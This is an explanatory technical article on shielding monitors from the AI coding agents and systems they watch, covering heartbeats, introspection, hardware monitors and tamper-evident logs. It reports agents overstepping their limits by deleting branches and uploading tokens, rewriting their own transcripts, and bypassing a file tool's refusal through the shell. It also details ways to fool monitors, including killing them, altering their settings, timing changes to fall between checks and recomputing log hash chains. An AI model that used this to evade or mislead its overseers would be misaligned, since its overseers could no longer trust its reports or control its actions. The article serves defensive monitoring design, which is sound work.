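# Protecting a monitor from the system it watches: out-of-band heartbeats, hardware attestation and shadow monitors

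## What can go wrong with a monitor, and what protecting it means

A monitor is a component that observes another system and raises an alarm or blocks an action when that system misbehaves. Antivirus software is a monitor, and so is the circuit that shuts down an overheating boiler. Most monitors share a machine, a network or a set of permissions with the system they watch, because that gives them access to the information they need. It also gives the monitored system some power over the monitor. For example, a program with administrator rights can shut down an antivirus process on the same machine. Protecting a monitor means removing that power, or at least making sure that somebody finds out when the monitored system uses it. Military computing faced this problem by the early 1970s, and AI developers have faced it again since 2025 because they now give language models broad access to computers.

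An AI coding agent is a convenient example. It is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and fetch web pages by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a physical computer called the host. A monitor reads the tool calls, checks whether each one fits the task, and sends its verdicts to a collector, a storage service in a separate cloud account that the agent has no password for. Suppose for now that the monitor is an ordinary process in the same virtual machine, which is the cheapest place to run it.

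Monitors of roughly this kind are in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent now routes each tool call through a classifier on several subscription plans, where it used to ask the user for approval. The reason is clear from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness. Overeagerness alone can also lead an agent to endanger a monitor that keeps it from finishing a task, and in 2026 some AI agents weakened their monitors.

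### Four failures, and a fifth case

The most direct failure is that the agent stops the monitor. Anyone with administrator rights in the virtual machine can end the monitor's process, and cutting its network link is nearly as effective. Either way, the collector receives no data, which also happens when the agent is idle.

Changing the monitor's code or settings is harder to notice, because the monitor keeps running and reporting with a rule missing or a threshold raised. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that each could write to its own settings file in the mode that bypasses permission checks. The study did not test whether the programs adopt the changes. It also found that Codex CLI keeps the verdicts of its model-based reviewer in a file that the agent can write to.

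A monitor can also work as intended but receive false or incomplete data. Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, which often doubles as the audit log. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI, in the same permissive mode, rewrote their own transcripts. All three products accepted a forged record as a genuine user message when they resumed a saved session. A monitor that relied on such a transcript would be checking a history that the agent had edited, and omissions can mislead it as badly as false entries.

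Then there is activity that takes a route the monitor does not cover. The monitor in the example reads tool calls. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the monitor receives one tool call, "run this script", and nothing about what the script goes on to do. Li and colleagues observed a simple version of this. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but its shell tool makes no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent ended up writing the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. (Five runs is a small number, and a result of five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.)

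In the fifth case, the monitor is intact and its data is true, but it misjudges that data. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent setting up a code repository reads a web guide that recommends a pre-commit hook, a script that runs each time somebody commits code. Many legitimate guides recommend one. Whether this hook steals a private key becomes visible only when it runs, so a monitor that must allow or refuse the write immediately has to decide without that evidence. The KAIROS system holds the write in a staging copy, lets the agent carry on, and decides at the last moment before the effect becomes irreversible. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads, this cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The threat model assumes that the attacker cannot reach the monitor, so the remaining attacks succeeded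 because the policy or the deciding model let them through.

Refusing everything doubtful does not solve this. A strict version of KAIROS completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% for the normal version, and any improvement in stopping attacks was within the variation between runs.

Protections against tampering keep a monitor running, unaltered and well supplied with data, but they don't by themselves stop it from misjudging what it sees. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the same limit for rules as opposed to models: an enforcement mechanism applies whatever policy its operator gives it and doesn't determine what that policy should be.

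### Three requirements from 1972

The standard test for a mechanism of this sort comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel behind the report worried about what Anderson called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write programs. Securing the building does not stop such a person. A coding agent is in much the same position, since it needs a shell and a network connection to do its job.

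*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements.

The monitor must be tamperproof. Anderson thought this too obvious to need much argument, since the checks are worthless if a program can alter the mechanism that performs them. The monitor in the example fails this requirement because it is a process inside a machine where the agent may well have administrator rights. Moving the monitor to the host would help a great deal.

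The mechanism must also be invoked every time. Moving the monitor to the host does not achieve this if it still reads only tool calls. Hempel and colleagues get closer by placing theirs at the boundary of the virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and home-made scripts all appear as the same file and network operations. This adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond. Anderson added that if the operator suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and verifiable. For example, if the operator of the coding agent exempts a backup tool to save time, that tool must meet the same requirements.

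Finally, the mechanism must be small enough that analysis and testing can cover it completely. Anderson illustrated this with GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked the memory references of user programs but suspended most of the checking while the operating system worked on a user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would answer this objection, but the mechanism would then contain 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson thought that attacking the system was no substitute for verifying it, because a team that finds no flaw still does not know whether the system is secure.

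A language model used as a monitor fails the size requirement, and there is no good way around this. When Li and colleagues graded existing defences for agents against the three requirements, rules written into the agent's own instructions met none of them, and external monitors whose correctness depends on a model only partly met the verifiability requirement. Designers can, however, split the job. In KAIROS, a comparatively simple mechanism intercepts every effect, a written policy decides most of them, and the model decides only those the policy leaves open, so an attacker who fools the model can influence only those decisions.

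Proofs about monitors are useful mainly because they identify the assumptions a monitor depends on. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can hold an agent to a stated contract whatever the model inside the agent does. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor's events correctly describe the actions. It no longer applies if the agent can act through a route the monitor doesn't cover, or if the monitor's data is false.

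### Where the checking stops

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security to hold. In the example, it includes the software that runs the virtual machine, the host's operating system, the monitor, and in practice whoever can log in to the collector's account. "Trusted" here means only that the rest depends on a component, even if that component is not trustworthy.

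A smaller base gives an attacker less to attack and makes mathematical proof feasible. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes a monitor that runs beside a Linux system on a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that keeps the two apart. The hypervisor's memory isolation is formally verified. This separation protects the monitor and gives it a complete view of the Linux side. The thesis also shows that an attacker can breach the isolation through the processor's cache, a fast memory that both sides share. The proofs had modelled a processor without a cache, so they did not hold for the real one, and Nemati had to add countermeasures and extend the verification to include caches.

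This leads to a regress. If the agent needs a monitor because it might misbehave, the monitor might fail too, and so might a second monitor watching the first. Anderson ran into this problem with build tools. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, could insert a hidden entrance into the security software it translates. Somebody must therefore either certify the compiler or check its output independently, and the tool used for checking must also be trusted.

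In practice, designs end the regress in one of three ways or a mixture of them. One is a root of trust, a small component that the designers assume is correct, such as a chip that holds a signing key. Hempel and colleagues are unusually open about the assumptions behind KAIROS. They assume, with nothing in the system to check it, that the channels they watch are the only ways out of the virtual machine, that the company hosting the model does not collude with the attacker, and that the host and the monitor are correct.

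Another approach is to have components check each other. The collector can raise an alarm when the monitor falls silent, and the monitor can raise one when the collector stops acknowledging its messages. Neither is the final authority, but an attacker who takes over one must still evade the other. The protection depends on how well the two are separated. If one stolen administrator password opens both, the theft is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several supposedly independent components.

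The remaining option is a person outside the system. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents escalates alerts to human safety and security teams. People are slow and few, but the more serious weakness is that they can judge only the alerts they receive. A human therefore ends the regress only if the monitored system cannot edit the alerts before they arrive.

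A channel is in-band if the monitored system uses or controls it, and out-of-band otherwise. If the monitor in the example sends its verdicts through the virtual machine's own network connection, it reports in-band, and an agent that can reconfigure the connection can hold back the reports. If the host observes the virtual machine from outside and reports over its own link, the reporting is out-of-band. A design can easily be partly in-band and partly out-of-band. Li and colleagues point out that a model-based monitor outside the agent still reads text that the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's reviewer even receives the agent's own justification for the action. The agent controls that part of the monitor's input wherever the monitor runs.

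### Preventing tampering and detecting it

Monitors can be preventive or detective. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a preventive monitor, which suspends a tool call, works out what state it would lead to, and either lets it proceed or blocks it and tells the agent why. OpenAI's internal monitor, as SecurityBrief New Zealand described it, was a detective monitor that reviewed actions after the agent had taken them.

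The protections around a monitor divide the same way. Placing the monitor in a separate security domain, meaning under a different set of permissions, is prevention, because the agent can no longer end the process or edit its files. Heartbeats, hardware attestation and shadow monitors only produce evidence. A heartbeat is a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals. The agent can still kill the monitor and act unwatched until someone notices the missing signal. Hardware attestation is a signed statement about which software a machine has loaded, and a shadow monitor is a second monitor whose findings somebody compares with the first one's. None of the three stops an agent unless something acts on the evidence, such as a fail-closed design that halts the agent when its monitor is unavailable.

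Relying on prevention alone would still be risky, because prevention usually fails without any sign. An agent can escape through a flaw in the virtual machine software while the operator still believes it is contained. Detection alerts a person to the failure so that they can respond.

| What goes wrong | In the example | What can prevent it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops the monitor | The process ends and the collector receives nothing | A separate security domain | A missing heartbeat; a shadow monitor that is still reporting |
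| The agent changes the monitor's code or settings | Reports continue, with a rule missing | A separate security domain; read-only settings | Hardware attestation, for whatever code and settings it measures; disagreement with a shadow monitor |
| The monitor receives false or incomplete data | The agent edits the transcript that the monitor reads | Records that the agent cannot write | Comparison with out-of-band telemetry; a shadow monitor with its own source of data |
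| Activity takes an uncovered route | A script does what no tool call mentions | Interception at the boundary of the virtual machine | File and network records from the host that match no tool call |
| An intact monitor misjudges true data | The monitor approves a harmful hook | None of these protections alone | A shadow monitor that makes different errors; human review |

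## Running the monitor in a separate security domain

In the coding-agent example, the monitor starts as an ordinary process in the agent's own virtual machine. An operator can move it to several other places, and each move takes away some of the agent's power over it. We can compare these places by assuming the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the monitored operating system, including its kernel, the core program that manages memory and devices. The places differ in what that attacker can still reach and in what the monitor can observe. A monitor further from the system usually receives less information.

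### From the same process to another machine

The closest place to run the monitor is inside the agent's own program, for example as a function that checks each tool call before the program runs it. This gives the monitor almost no protection, because anyone who can alter the program's memory, code or settings can also alter the monitor, without needing administrator rights.

A separate process on the same operating system is safe only from users without administrator rights. Garfinkel and Rosenblum reviewed existing monitors in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). Some products hid the monitoring process and its files, but attackers easily defeated this. Others moved the monitor into the kernel, but Linux let an administrator load new code into the kernel or write to its memory directly, and disabling those functions broke legitimate software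 such as the graphical display. Linux has changed since 2003, but a monitor in the kernel still shares its memory with all other kernel code, so a flaw in any driver can expose it.

The monitor can be moved one step further out, into the hypervisor beneath the virtual machine, where an attacker inside the virtual machine can no longer access its memory. The attacker can still reach the data that the monitor reads and the hypervisor itself, which has to respond to whatever the virtual machine does. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected most flaws to be in the drivers behind the simulated disks and network cards. They trusted the hypervisor because it was simple, and cited two research systems of about 30,000 lines of code. That argument is weaker now because, as Moon (2017) notes in *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks*, hypervisors have grown more complex and researchers keep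 reporting more flaws in them. The formally verified hypervisor in Nemati's thesis is one way to regain simplicity, but that work covers only single-core processors.

Some processors have a security mode with its own memory, which the operating system can neither read nor change. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, this is System Management Mode, which runs parts of the firmware, the software built into the machine. The attacker can still trigger the mode at will and supply some of the data that its code handles. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2017) recount in *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* that researchers have repeatedly used this to run their own code inside System Management Mode. A monitor in such a mode also takes processor time from the operating system. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues,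 gives this as a reason for using a coprocessor.

A coprocessor has its own processor and memory, but the attacker can still reach the main memory it reads, any channel it uses to exchange messages with the host, and sometimes its power supply or reset signal. The coprocessor need not be bought separately. Zhou and colleagues ran their monitor on the Intel Management Engine, a small computer that Intel already builds into its chipsets.

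Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main circuit board that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. It keeps running when the operating system is down, which makes it an attractive place for a monitor. But it often accepts commands from both the operating system and the network, so an attacker can try to exploit it through either. A programmable network card is similar, except that it receives only network traffic, which the attacker composes. If either device accepts software updates from the host, the attacker may be able to replace the monitor.

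Finally, the monitor can run on another machine under another account. The attacker then controls only the data that machine receives and any login that works on it, but the monitor can observe less of the host. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that a network monitor keeps reporting after an attacker has taken over the host, but cannot observe what happens inside it. They add that a careful attacker can craft traffic whose effect on the host is hard to infer. Network logs and electromagnetic emissions provide some of the missing information.

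### Virtual machine introspection and the semantic gap

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted a monitor that could see as much as one inside the machine while being as well protected as one outside it. Their method, virtual machine introspection, relies on three abilities of a hypervisor. Isolation prevents software in the virtual machine from changing the monitor. Inspection gives the monitor access to the virtual machine's entire state, including its memory, disks and processor registers. Interposition lets the monitor intercept certain operations, such as a write to protected memory, before they take effect.

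But the hypervisor provides this state in raw form. Memory is a long sequence of bytes, with no labels to show which of them represent a running process or an open file. To check that nobody has altered sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on Linux, the monitor must first find where the program's code is in memory and which parts of it are still on disk. This information is in the kernel's own tables, whose layout changes between versions. The difference between the raw state and its meaning is called the semantic gap.

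Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, interprets the virtual machine's memory with a tool that Linux developers use to examine the memory of a crashed system. The tool takes the layout of the kernel's tables from the kernel's debugging information and uses it to turn bytes into a list of processes or network connections. Short policy programs then check the result. One logs in to the virtual machine, runs the usual commands for listing processes, and compares their output with the list from memory. A process that appears only in memory is a sign that somebody has tampered with the machine. Another policy marks the kernel's code and its most sensitive tables as read-only, and halts the virtual machine if anything tries to write there.

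At least one policy detected or blocked each of the eight attacks in the results table. The write protection stopped all three kernel-level backdoors from installing, with no measurable slowdown on a processor-heavy task. The test was not very demanding, because the attacks were existing public tools that nobody had written to get past Livewire, and one policy simply searched memory for the signatures of known attacks. The word "adore" works as a signature for a rootkit of that name when a scanner looks through selected files, but it initially produced false alarms when Livewire searched all of memory.

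An attacker who expects a monitor can exploit the semantic gap. When a program asks the kernel for a service, the kernel looks up the address of the right function in its system call table. A rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, often replaces some of these addresses with addresses of its own code, so the table is an obvious thing to monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe attackers who made the kernel use a different table and left the original untouched, so the monitor kept checking a table that was no longer in use.

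Livewire blocks the changes that make this particular substitution possible. But many other kernel tables change legitimately all the time, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum conceded that they had dealt only with the most obvious cases. They aimed to ensure that an attacker who rearranges the kernel should not be able to take over the monitor, though the attacker may escape the policies that depend on the kernel's layout. This weaker guarantee seems about right for this kind of monitor. It requires the part that interprets memory to treat everything it reads as potentially hostile. For example, a list that loops back on itself could make the interpreter run forever. Livewire therefore runs the interpreter as a separate process with few privileges, which the rest of the monitor can kill and restart.

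Moving the monitor into hardware does not close the gap. Hwang, Yang and colleagues write in *RiskiM* that basically all external monitors have this problem and that an attacker can easily exploit it. Coding agents add another difficulty, because a monitor on the host can reconstruct which file the agent deleted, but the deletion doesn't show whether the user asked for it. The tool calls and the transcript might show this, but the agent writes them. An operator who wants to know both what happened and why has to collect the two records separately, and should believe the host's record where they disagree.

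### Copilot, and how much periodic checks miss

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) runs the monitor without a hypervisor, on a card that plugs into a server. The card is a complete small computer, and it reads the server's memory by direct memory access, which doesn't involve the server's kernel. A separate cable connects the card to an administrator's laptop, so its reports travel out-of-band. The laptop also polls the card at intervals, because an attacker could switch the server off or keep resetting the card.

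Copilot avoids much of the semantic gap by checking only memory that should stay the same. It computes cryptographic hashes of the kernel's code, the code of any loaded modules, and the system call table, and compares them with hashes taken when the administrator believed the machine was clean. Petroni and colleagues installed 12 publicly available rootkits one at a time, and Copilot detected each within 30 seconds. It needs no prior knowledge of a rootkit because it reacts to any change in the hashed memory.

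The card can detect a rootkit only if the rootkit changes something the card hashes. The prototype covered only one of the kernel's many tables of function addresses, and Petroni and colleagues admitted that this left plenty of openings for a clever rootkit. If the kernel was already compromised when the card took its first hashes, the card would treat the compromised version as correct. A person also had to decide whether each reported change was an attack or an administrator loading a driver.

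The checks also slow the server down, probably because the card competes with the processor and the network card for access to memory. Continuous checking reduced a web server's throughput by 13.5%, while a check every 30 seconds reduced it by 0.84%. Checking less often delays the alarm for a permanent change and may miss a change that the attacker quickly undoes.

Suppose a temporary change to memory lasts d seconds and the monitor inspects memory every T seconds. If the change begins at a random moment, the wait until the next inspection is equally likely to be any length between 0 and T. The monitor catches the change if the wait is shorter than d, so the probability of catching it is d/T when d is less than T, and 1 otherwise. If the change lasts 2 seconds and inspections are 30 seconds apart, that probability is 2/30, or about 7%. An attacker could make such a change ten times, at independent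 random moments, and still have an even chance of never being detected.

The table below combines the slowdowns that Petroni and colleagues measured with the results of this formula, treating each inspection as instantaneous.

| Time between inspections | Web throughput lost | Chance of catching a 2-second change | Average delay in catching a permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% | 7% | 15 seconds |
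| 15 seconds | 1.59% | 13% | 7.5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% | 40% | 2.5 seconds |

The monitor would have to inspect memory at least every 2 seconds to be certain of catching a change that lasts 2 seconds. Based on extrapolation from the table, this would reduce throughput by roughly 10%, and the attacker could respond by making the change shorter.

The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who does can make the change just after one inspection and undo it just before the next, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. Petroni and colleagues suggested inspecting at random intervals. This doesn't raise the chance of detection above 7%, but it stops the attacker from timing changes to avoid inspections.

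Suppose the monitor inspects memory at a random moment in each 30-second window. An attacker who notices the inspection, perhaps from a brief slowdown, knows that the rest of the window is safe. The monitor can prevent this by making an inspection equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place. The chance of catching a change that lasts d seconds is then 1 − e^(−d/T), where T is the average number of seconds between inspections. With an average of 30 seconds, the chance of catching the 2-second change is 6.4%. However, some gaps between inspections will be long, so a change lasting a full 30 seconds would escape 37% of the time, whereas inspections at fixed 30-second intervals would always catch it. Moon similarly objects that random timing produces some inspections so close together that they add little and others with long gaps between them.

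### Vigilare: reacting to the change itself

A better remedy is to have the attacker's change trigger the inspection, so that it no longer matters how long the change lasts. Moon's thesis describes Vigilare, a monitor from 2012 that works this way. The processor and the memory exchange data over a bus, a set of wires that several components share. Vigilare adds a circuit that reads the bus traffic and compares the address of every write with the area that holds the kernel's code and fixed tables. Nothing should write to that area while the system is running, so any write to it justifies an alarm. The circuit forwards only these writes to a small separate computer, because that computer could not keep up with the full traffic.

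Moon compared Vigilare with a periodic monitor modelled on Copilot. A test rootkit altered the system call table and restored it after a set time of between 10 milliseconds and one second. Vigilare caught all 500 of these attacks with no discernible slowdown. When the periodic monitor inspected once a second, it caught at most 5% of the attacks that lasted less than 50 milliseconds, as predicted by dividing the attack's duration by the interval between inspections (d/T). When it inspected every 50 milliseconds, it caught every attack longer than that, but performance on a memory benchmark fell by 17.5% on average and by about 40% in the worst case.

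The circuit detects a write on its way to memory, so it doesn't have to wait for a periodic inspection. A later version also prevents the change by holding each write for one clock cycle while it checks the address, then discarding the write if the address is off limits. The kernel in main memory stays intact, and the machine can recover without a restart.

Vigilare solves the timing problem but does not close the semantic gap. The version Moon tested missed a rootkit that altered only data the kernel routinely changes, because it monitored only the fixed areas. A later prototype, KI-Mon, extends coverage to some changeable data. For example, it keeps a list of legitimate values for certain function addresses and reports any write of a value not on the list. Someone has to write such rules for each kind of data, so coverage grows slowly.

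Other changes appear on the bus late or not at all. Many processors have write-back caches, which hold altered data inside the processor and copy it to main memory only later. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Extrax*, found that such caches seriously undermine monitors that read the bus, and proposed an extra hardware unit to extract the missing information. Chevalier and colleagues point to another weakness involving CR3, a register that tells the processor where to find the tables that translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Researchers have shown that an attacker can evade external monitors by changing CR3, which is much like substituting the system call table, but at a lower level. The monitors cannot read the register, so they keep checking memory that the processor no longer uses.

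### A coprocessor for System Management Mode

System Management Mode is hard to monitor because nothing outside it can access its memory, including a card like Copilot's. It is also a valuable target. On x86 machines, only code in this mode may rewrite the stored firmware once the operating system is running, so an attacker who takes control of it can survive a restart.

Chevalier and colleagues modified a compiler so that it inserts instructions into the firmware that send messages to a coprocessor. The firmware sends a message at the start and end of every function, and before every call to an address computed at run time. The coprocessor has a list of the permitted destinations for each such call and its own record of where each function should return. A message that doesn't match these means that somebody has diverted the program. The firmware also sends the values of a few critical registers,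 including CR3. The semantic gap disappears for these items because the firmware itself supplies the information.

This would normally be a bad idea, because the monitor now relies on messages from the system it watches. In this design, the messages pass through a hardware queue that the main processor can add to but cannot edit, and the queue accepts them only while the processor is in System Management Mode. To send false messages, an attacker would first have to divert the firmware, and the diversion would produce a message that reveals it. Chevalier and colleagues state three assumptions behind this argument: the machine starts up with genuine firmware, the attacker cannot overwrite the reporting instructions, and the firmware has no flaw that allows forged messages without a diversion. An ordinary coding agent would satisfy none of them, because a language model has no fixed list of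 permitted steps to compare its reports against.

The monitor detected all four test attacks, which the researchers had modelled on published flaws in real firmware, and raised no false alarms. They ran the tests in software that imitates the hardware, so the timings are estimates. The firmware routine that sent the most messages took about 52 microseconds, nearly all of it spent sending them. Intel considers up to 150 microseconds acceptable for such an interruption. The coprocessor took about 230 microseconds to process the messages.

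The alarm therefore comes less than a millisecond after the attack. Chevalier and colleagues consider this fast enough, because they want to stop an attacker from remaining in the firmware, and the coprocessor can still restore a safe state. It would be too slow for irreversible actions, which the monitor has to hold until it has decided whether to allow them, as the blocking version of Vigilare does.

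### When the separation is only nominal

All of these designs assume that the barrier between the monitor and the monitored system has no gaps, but operators often create gaps for convenience.

Shared credentials are the simplest way for this separation to fail. Suppose the engineer who maintains both the agent and the collector once logged in to the collector's cloud account from the agent's virtual machine and left an access token in a file. The agent can read that file, so the agent and the collector are effectively in one security domain. An agent could plausibly come across such a token, since one of Anthropic's agents uploaded an engineer's token to a computing cluster. The fix is to give the collector's administrators separate credentials and never use them on a machine the agent can reach.

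Update channels are easier to overlook. Many companies keep their monitoring software in a code repository and install every new version automatically. A coding agent that can write to this repository can change the monitor without attacking the host or the hypervisor, and the change may look like routine maintenance. It helps to put the monitor's repository under different permissions and to require a person to approve each release through an account the agent cannot use.

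Administrators control hypervisors and servers through management networks. If the virtual machine can reach such a network, the separation depends on the login check of every device on that network. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recommended reducing this risk by using a hypervisor that has no network connection of its own, or has that connection switched off. A baseboard management controller is hard to isolate this way because it exists for remote administration.

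In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software from the firmware maker AMI. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the flaw lets a remote attacker who can connect to the controller bypass its login check. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity 10.0, the maximum, and locates it in the Redfish Host Interface, which software on a server uses to communicate with that server's controller. An attacker who already controls the monitored operating system may therefore be able to exploit the flaw without access to the management network.

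Censys explains that the controller is outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. An attacker who takes over the controller can reach a monitor on the host or in the hypervisor from the layer beneath it, and a monitor on the controller itself is compromised immediately.

AMI released its patches by 11 March 2025. Repair was slow because each server manufacturer then had to build the patches into its own updates, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, and operators had to take their servers out of service to install them. At that point there was no evidence of attacks, but on 25 June, 106 days after the patches, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists 16 July as the deadline for action and includes advice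 to stop using the product if no fix is available.

It was the first controller flaw in CISA's catalogue, but researchers had been reporting others for years. The Hacker News compared it to a 2023 flaw that also let attackers bypass authentication and had a similar impact. The catalogue lists only flaws known to have been exploited, and few operators can detect an intrusion on a controller, so the lack of earlier entries is weak evidence that attackers had left controllers alone.

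Eclypsium lists AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use MegaRAC controller software. An operator who moves the monitor to a second server of a different make may therefore still have the same software on both controllers, and one flaw could compromise both machines. To avoid this common-cause failure, the operator has to check which software each controller runs, keep both controllers on a network that the agent's virtual machine cannot reach, and disable the host interface where the manufacturer allows it.

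## Records and signals the monitored system cannot write

Moving the monitor to another machine protects its code and settings, but it still depends on the data it receives. Two of the agents that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite their own session transcripts. Such an agent could delete a customer database and then remove the command from the transcript. A monitor reading that transcript would raise no alarm, even on a well-separated server. Falsified transcripts were also part of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

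### Ranking evidence by who produces it

The agent's own account, which includes the transcript, its summary of its work and the reasons it gives, is the easiest source to falsify. A monitor can hardly ignore it, because no other source contains the agent's reasons. The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating this account as a claim, not as evidence.

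Logs from the agent's machine are more reliable than the agent's own account, as long as the agent has no administrator rights there. The kernel can record every program launch and file access, whether or not the agent mentions them. But an attacker with administrator rights can forge or suppress these records. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main argument for monitoring a machine from outside. Hypervisor events, such as writes to a virtual disk, are harder to falsify because the attacker must first escape from the virtual machine. The monitor must still work out which files and programs these low-level events correspond to, a problem known as the semantic gap.

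A network gateway that carries all of the virtual machine's traffic records which addresses the agent contacted and how much data it sent, but encryption usually hides the content. The service that receives a request decrypts it, so the service's log can show that the agent deleted a branch or exported a table. The service writes this log, although the agent chooses the requests that it records. For a coding agent, this log is often the best evidence available, because the worst damage tends to happen in other systems, such as a production database, which is harder to rebuild than a virtual machine.

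Service logs have practical weaknesses, though. They name the account that made a request, so if the agent uses an engineer's token, the log attributes its actions to the engineer. The TechRadar piece therefore recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials. It also criticises guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026, which lists the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as layers to monitor but omits records of access grants and tokens. Services also typically keep logs for only 90 days. According to the same piece, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

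Physical measurements, such as power consumption or radio emissions, don't pass through the machine's software. They are hard to falsify but contain little information about what the agent was doing.

| Source | Who or what produces it | What an attacker needs to falsify it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent | Nothing beyond the agent's normal access | Whatever the agent omits |
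| Logs from its machine | The operating system | Administrator rights on the machine | Events that the logging rules don't cover |
| Hypervisor events | The hypervisor | An escape from the virtual machine | The purpose of an action |
| Gateway logs | The network gateway | Control of the gateway | Encrypted content; activity inside the machine |
| Receiving-service logs | The service that carries out the request | Administrator rights on the service | Activity elsewhere; who used a shared account |
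| Physical measurements | A sensor near the machine | Access to the sensor, or work that imitates harmless emissions | Nearly all content |

This ranking assumes that the agent has not found a token with administrator rights on one of the other systems.

### How a log can reveal tampering

Many records still have to start on the monitored machine, because no outside source is detailed enough. Intruders often tamper with them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a report that investigators found signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they examined. A tamper-evident log does not stop an intruder from changing entries, but it lets someone else detect the changes. Much of the standard method for building such logs comes from *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998).

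The logger first numbers the entries, so a missing one leaves a gap. This mostly reveals accidental losses, since an attacker who can edit the log can also renumber it.

The logger then links the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function, the hash of that entry is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), starting from a fixed h₀. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

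The table shows a log with four entries, using invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the attacker alters entry 2 and recalculates | Hash after the attacker removes entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the repository | a41f | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Agent reads a private key (altered to "reads the manual") | 7c09 | e2b8 | 7c09 |
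| 3 | Agent connects to an outside address | 53de | 19c4 | 53de |
| 4 | Agent uploads a file | b870 | 6fa3 | – |

Suppose the attacker alters entry 2 to hide the theft of the key. If the attacker leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the second one gets e2b8 instead of the stored 7c09. Replacing 7c09 with e2b8 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose hash depends on the old value. But the attacker can also recalculate the third and fourth hashes almost instantly, which makes the chain consistent again. It now ends in 6fa3 instead of b870, but someone who has only the log cannot tell that the ending has changed.

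Deleting the last entry, entry 4, is even easier because no entry depends on a later one. The attacker doesn't have to recalculate anything, and the remaining entries still have the right numbers and hashes.

Both attacks fail if somebody outside the machine has a checkpoint, a record that the log had four entries and ended in b870. To create one, the machine signs its latest entry number and hash with a private key, and the collector stores them. An attacker who takes over the machine may be able to sign new checkpoints, but cannot withdraw the old ones from the collector. But a checkpoint covers only entries up to the one it records. If the latest checkpoint dates from entry 2, the collector can detect a change to entry 2 but not the removal of entry 4.

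Machines can also store checkpoints for each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine regularly enter another machine's latest hash in its own log. An attacker who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the others too, or they will contradict it.

### Keys that protect earlier entries

A laptop that is offline can't send checkpoints. Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines like this, which only occasionally contact a trusted machine elsewhere. The two machines share a secret starting key. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key Aₙ to compute an authentication code, a tag that only someone with that key can produce. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ), and erases the old one. The trusted machine can compute all the later keys from the starting key and check every tag.

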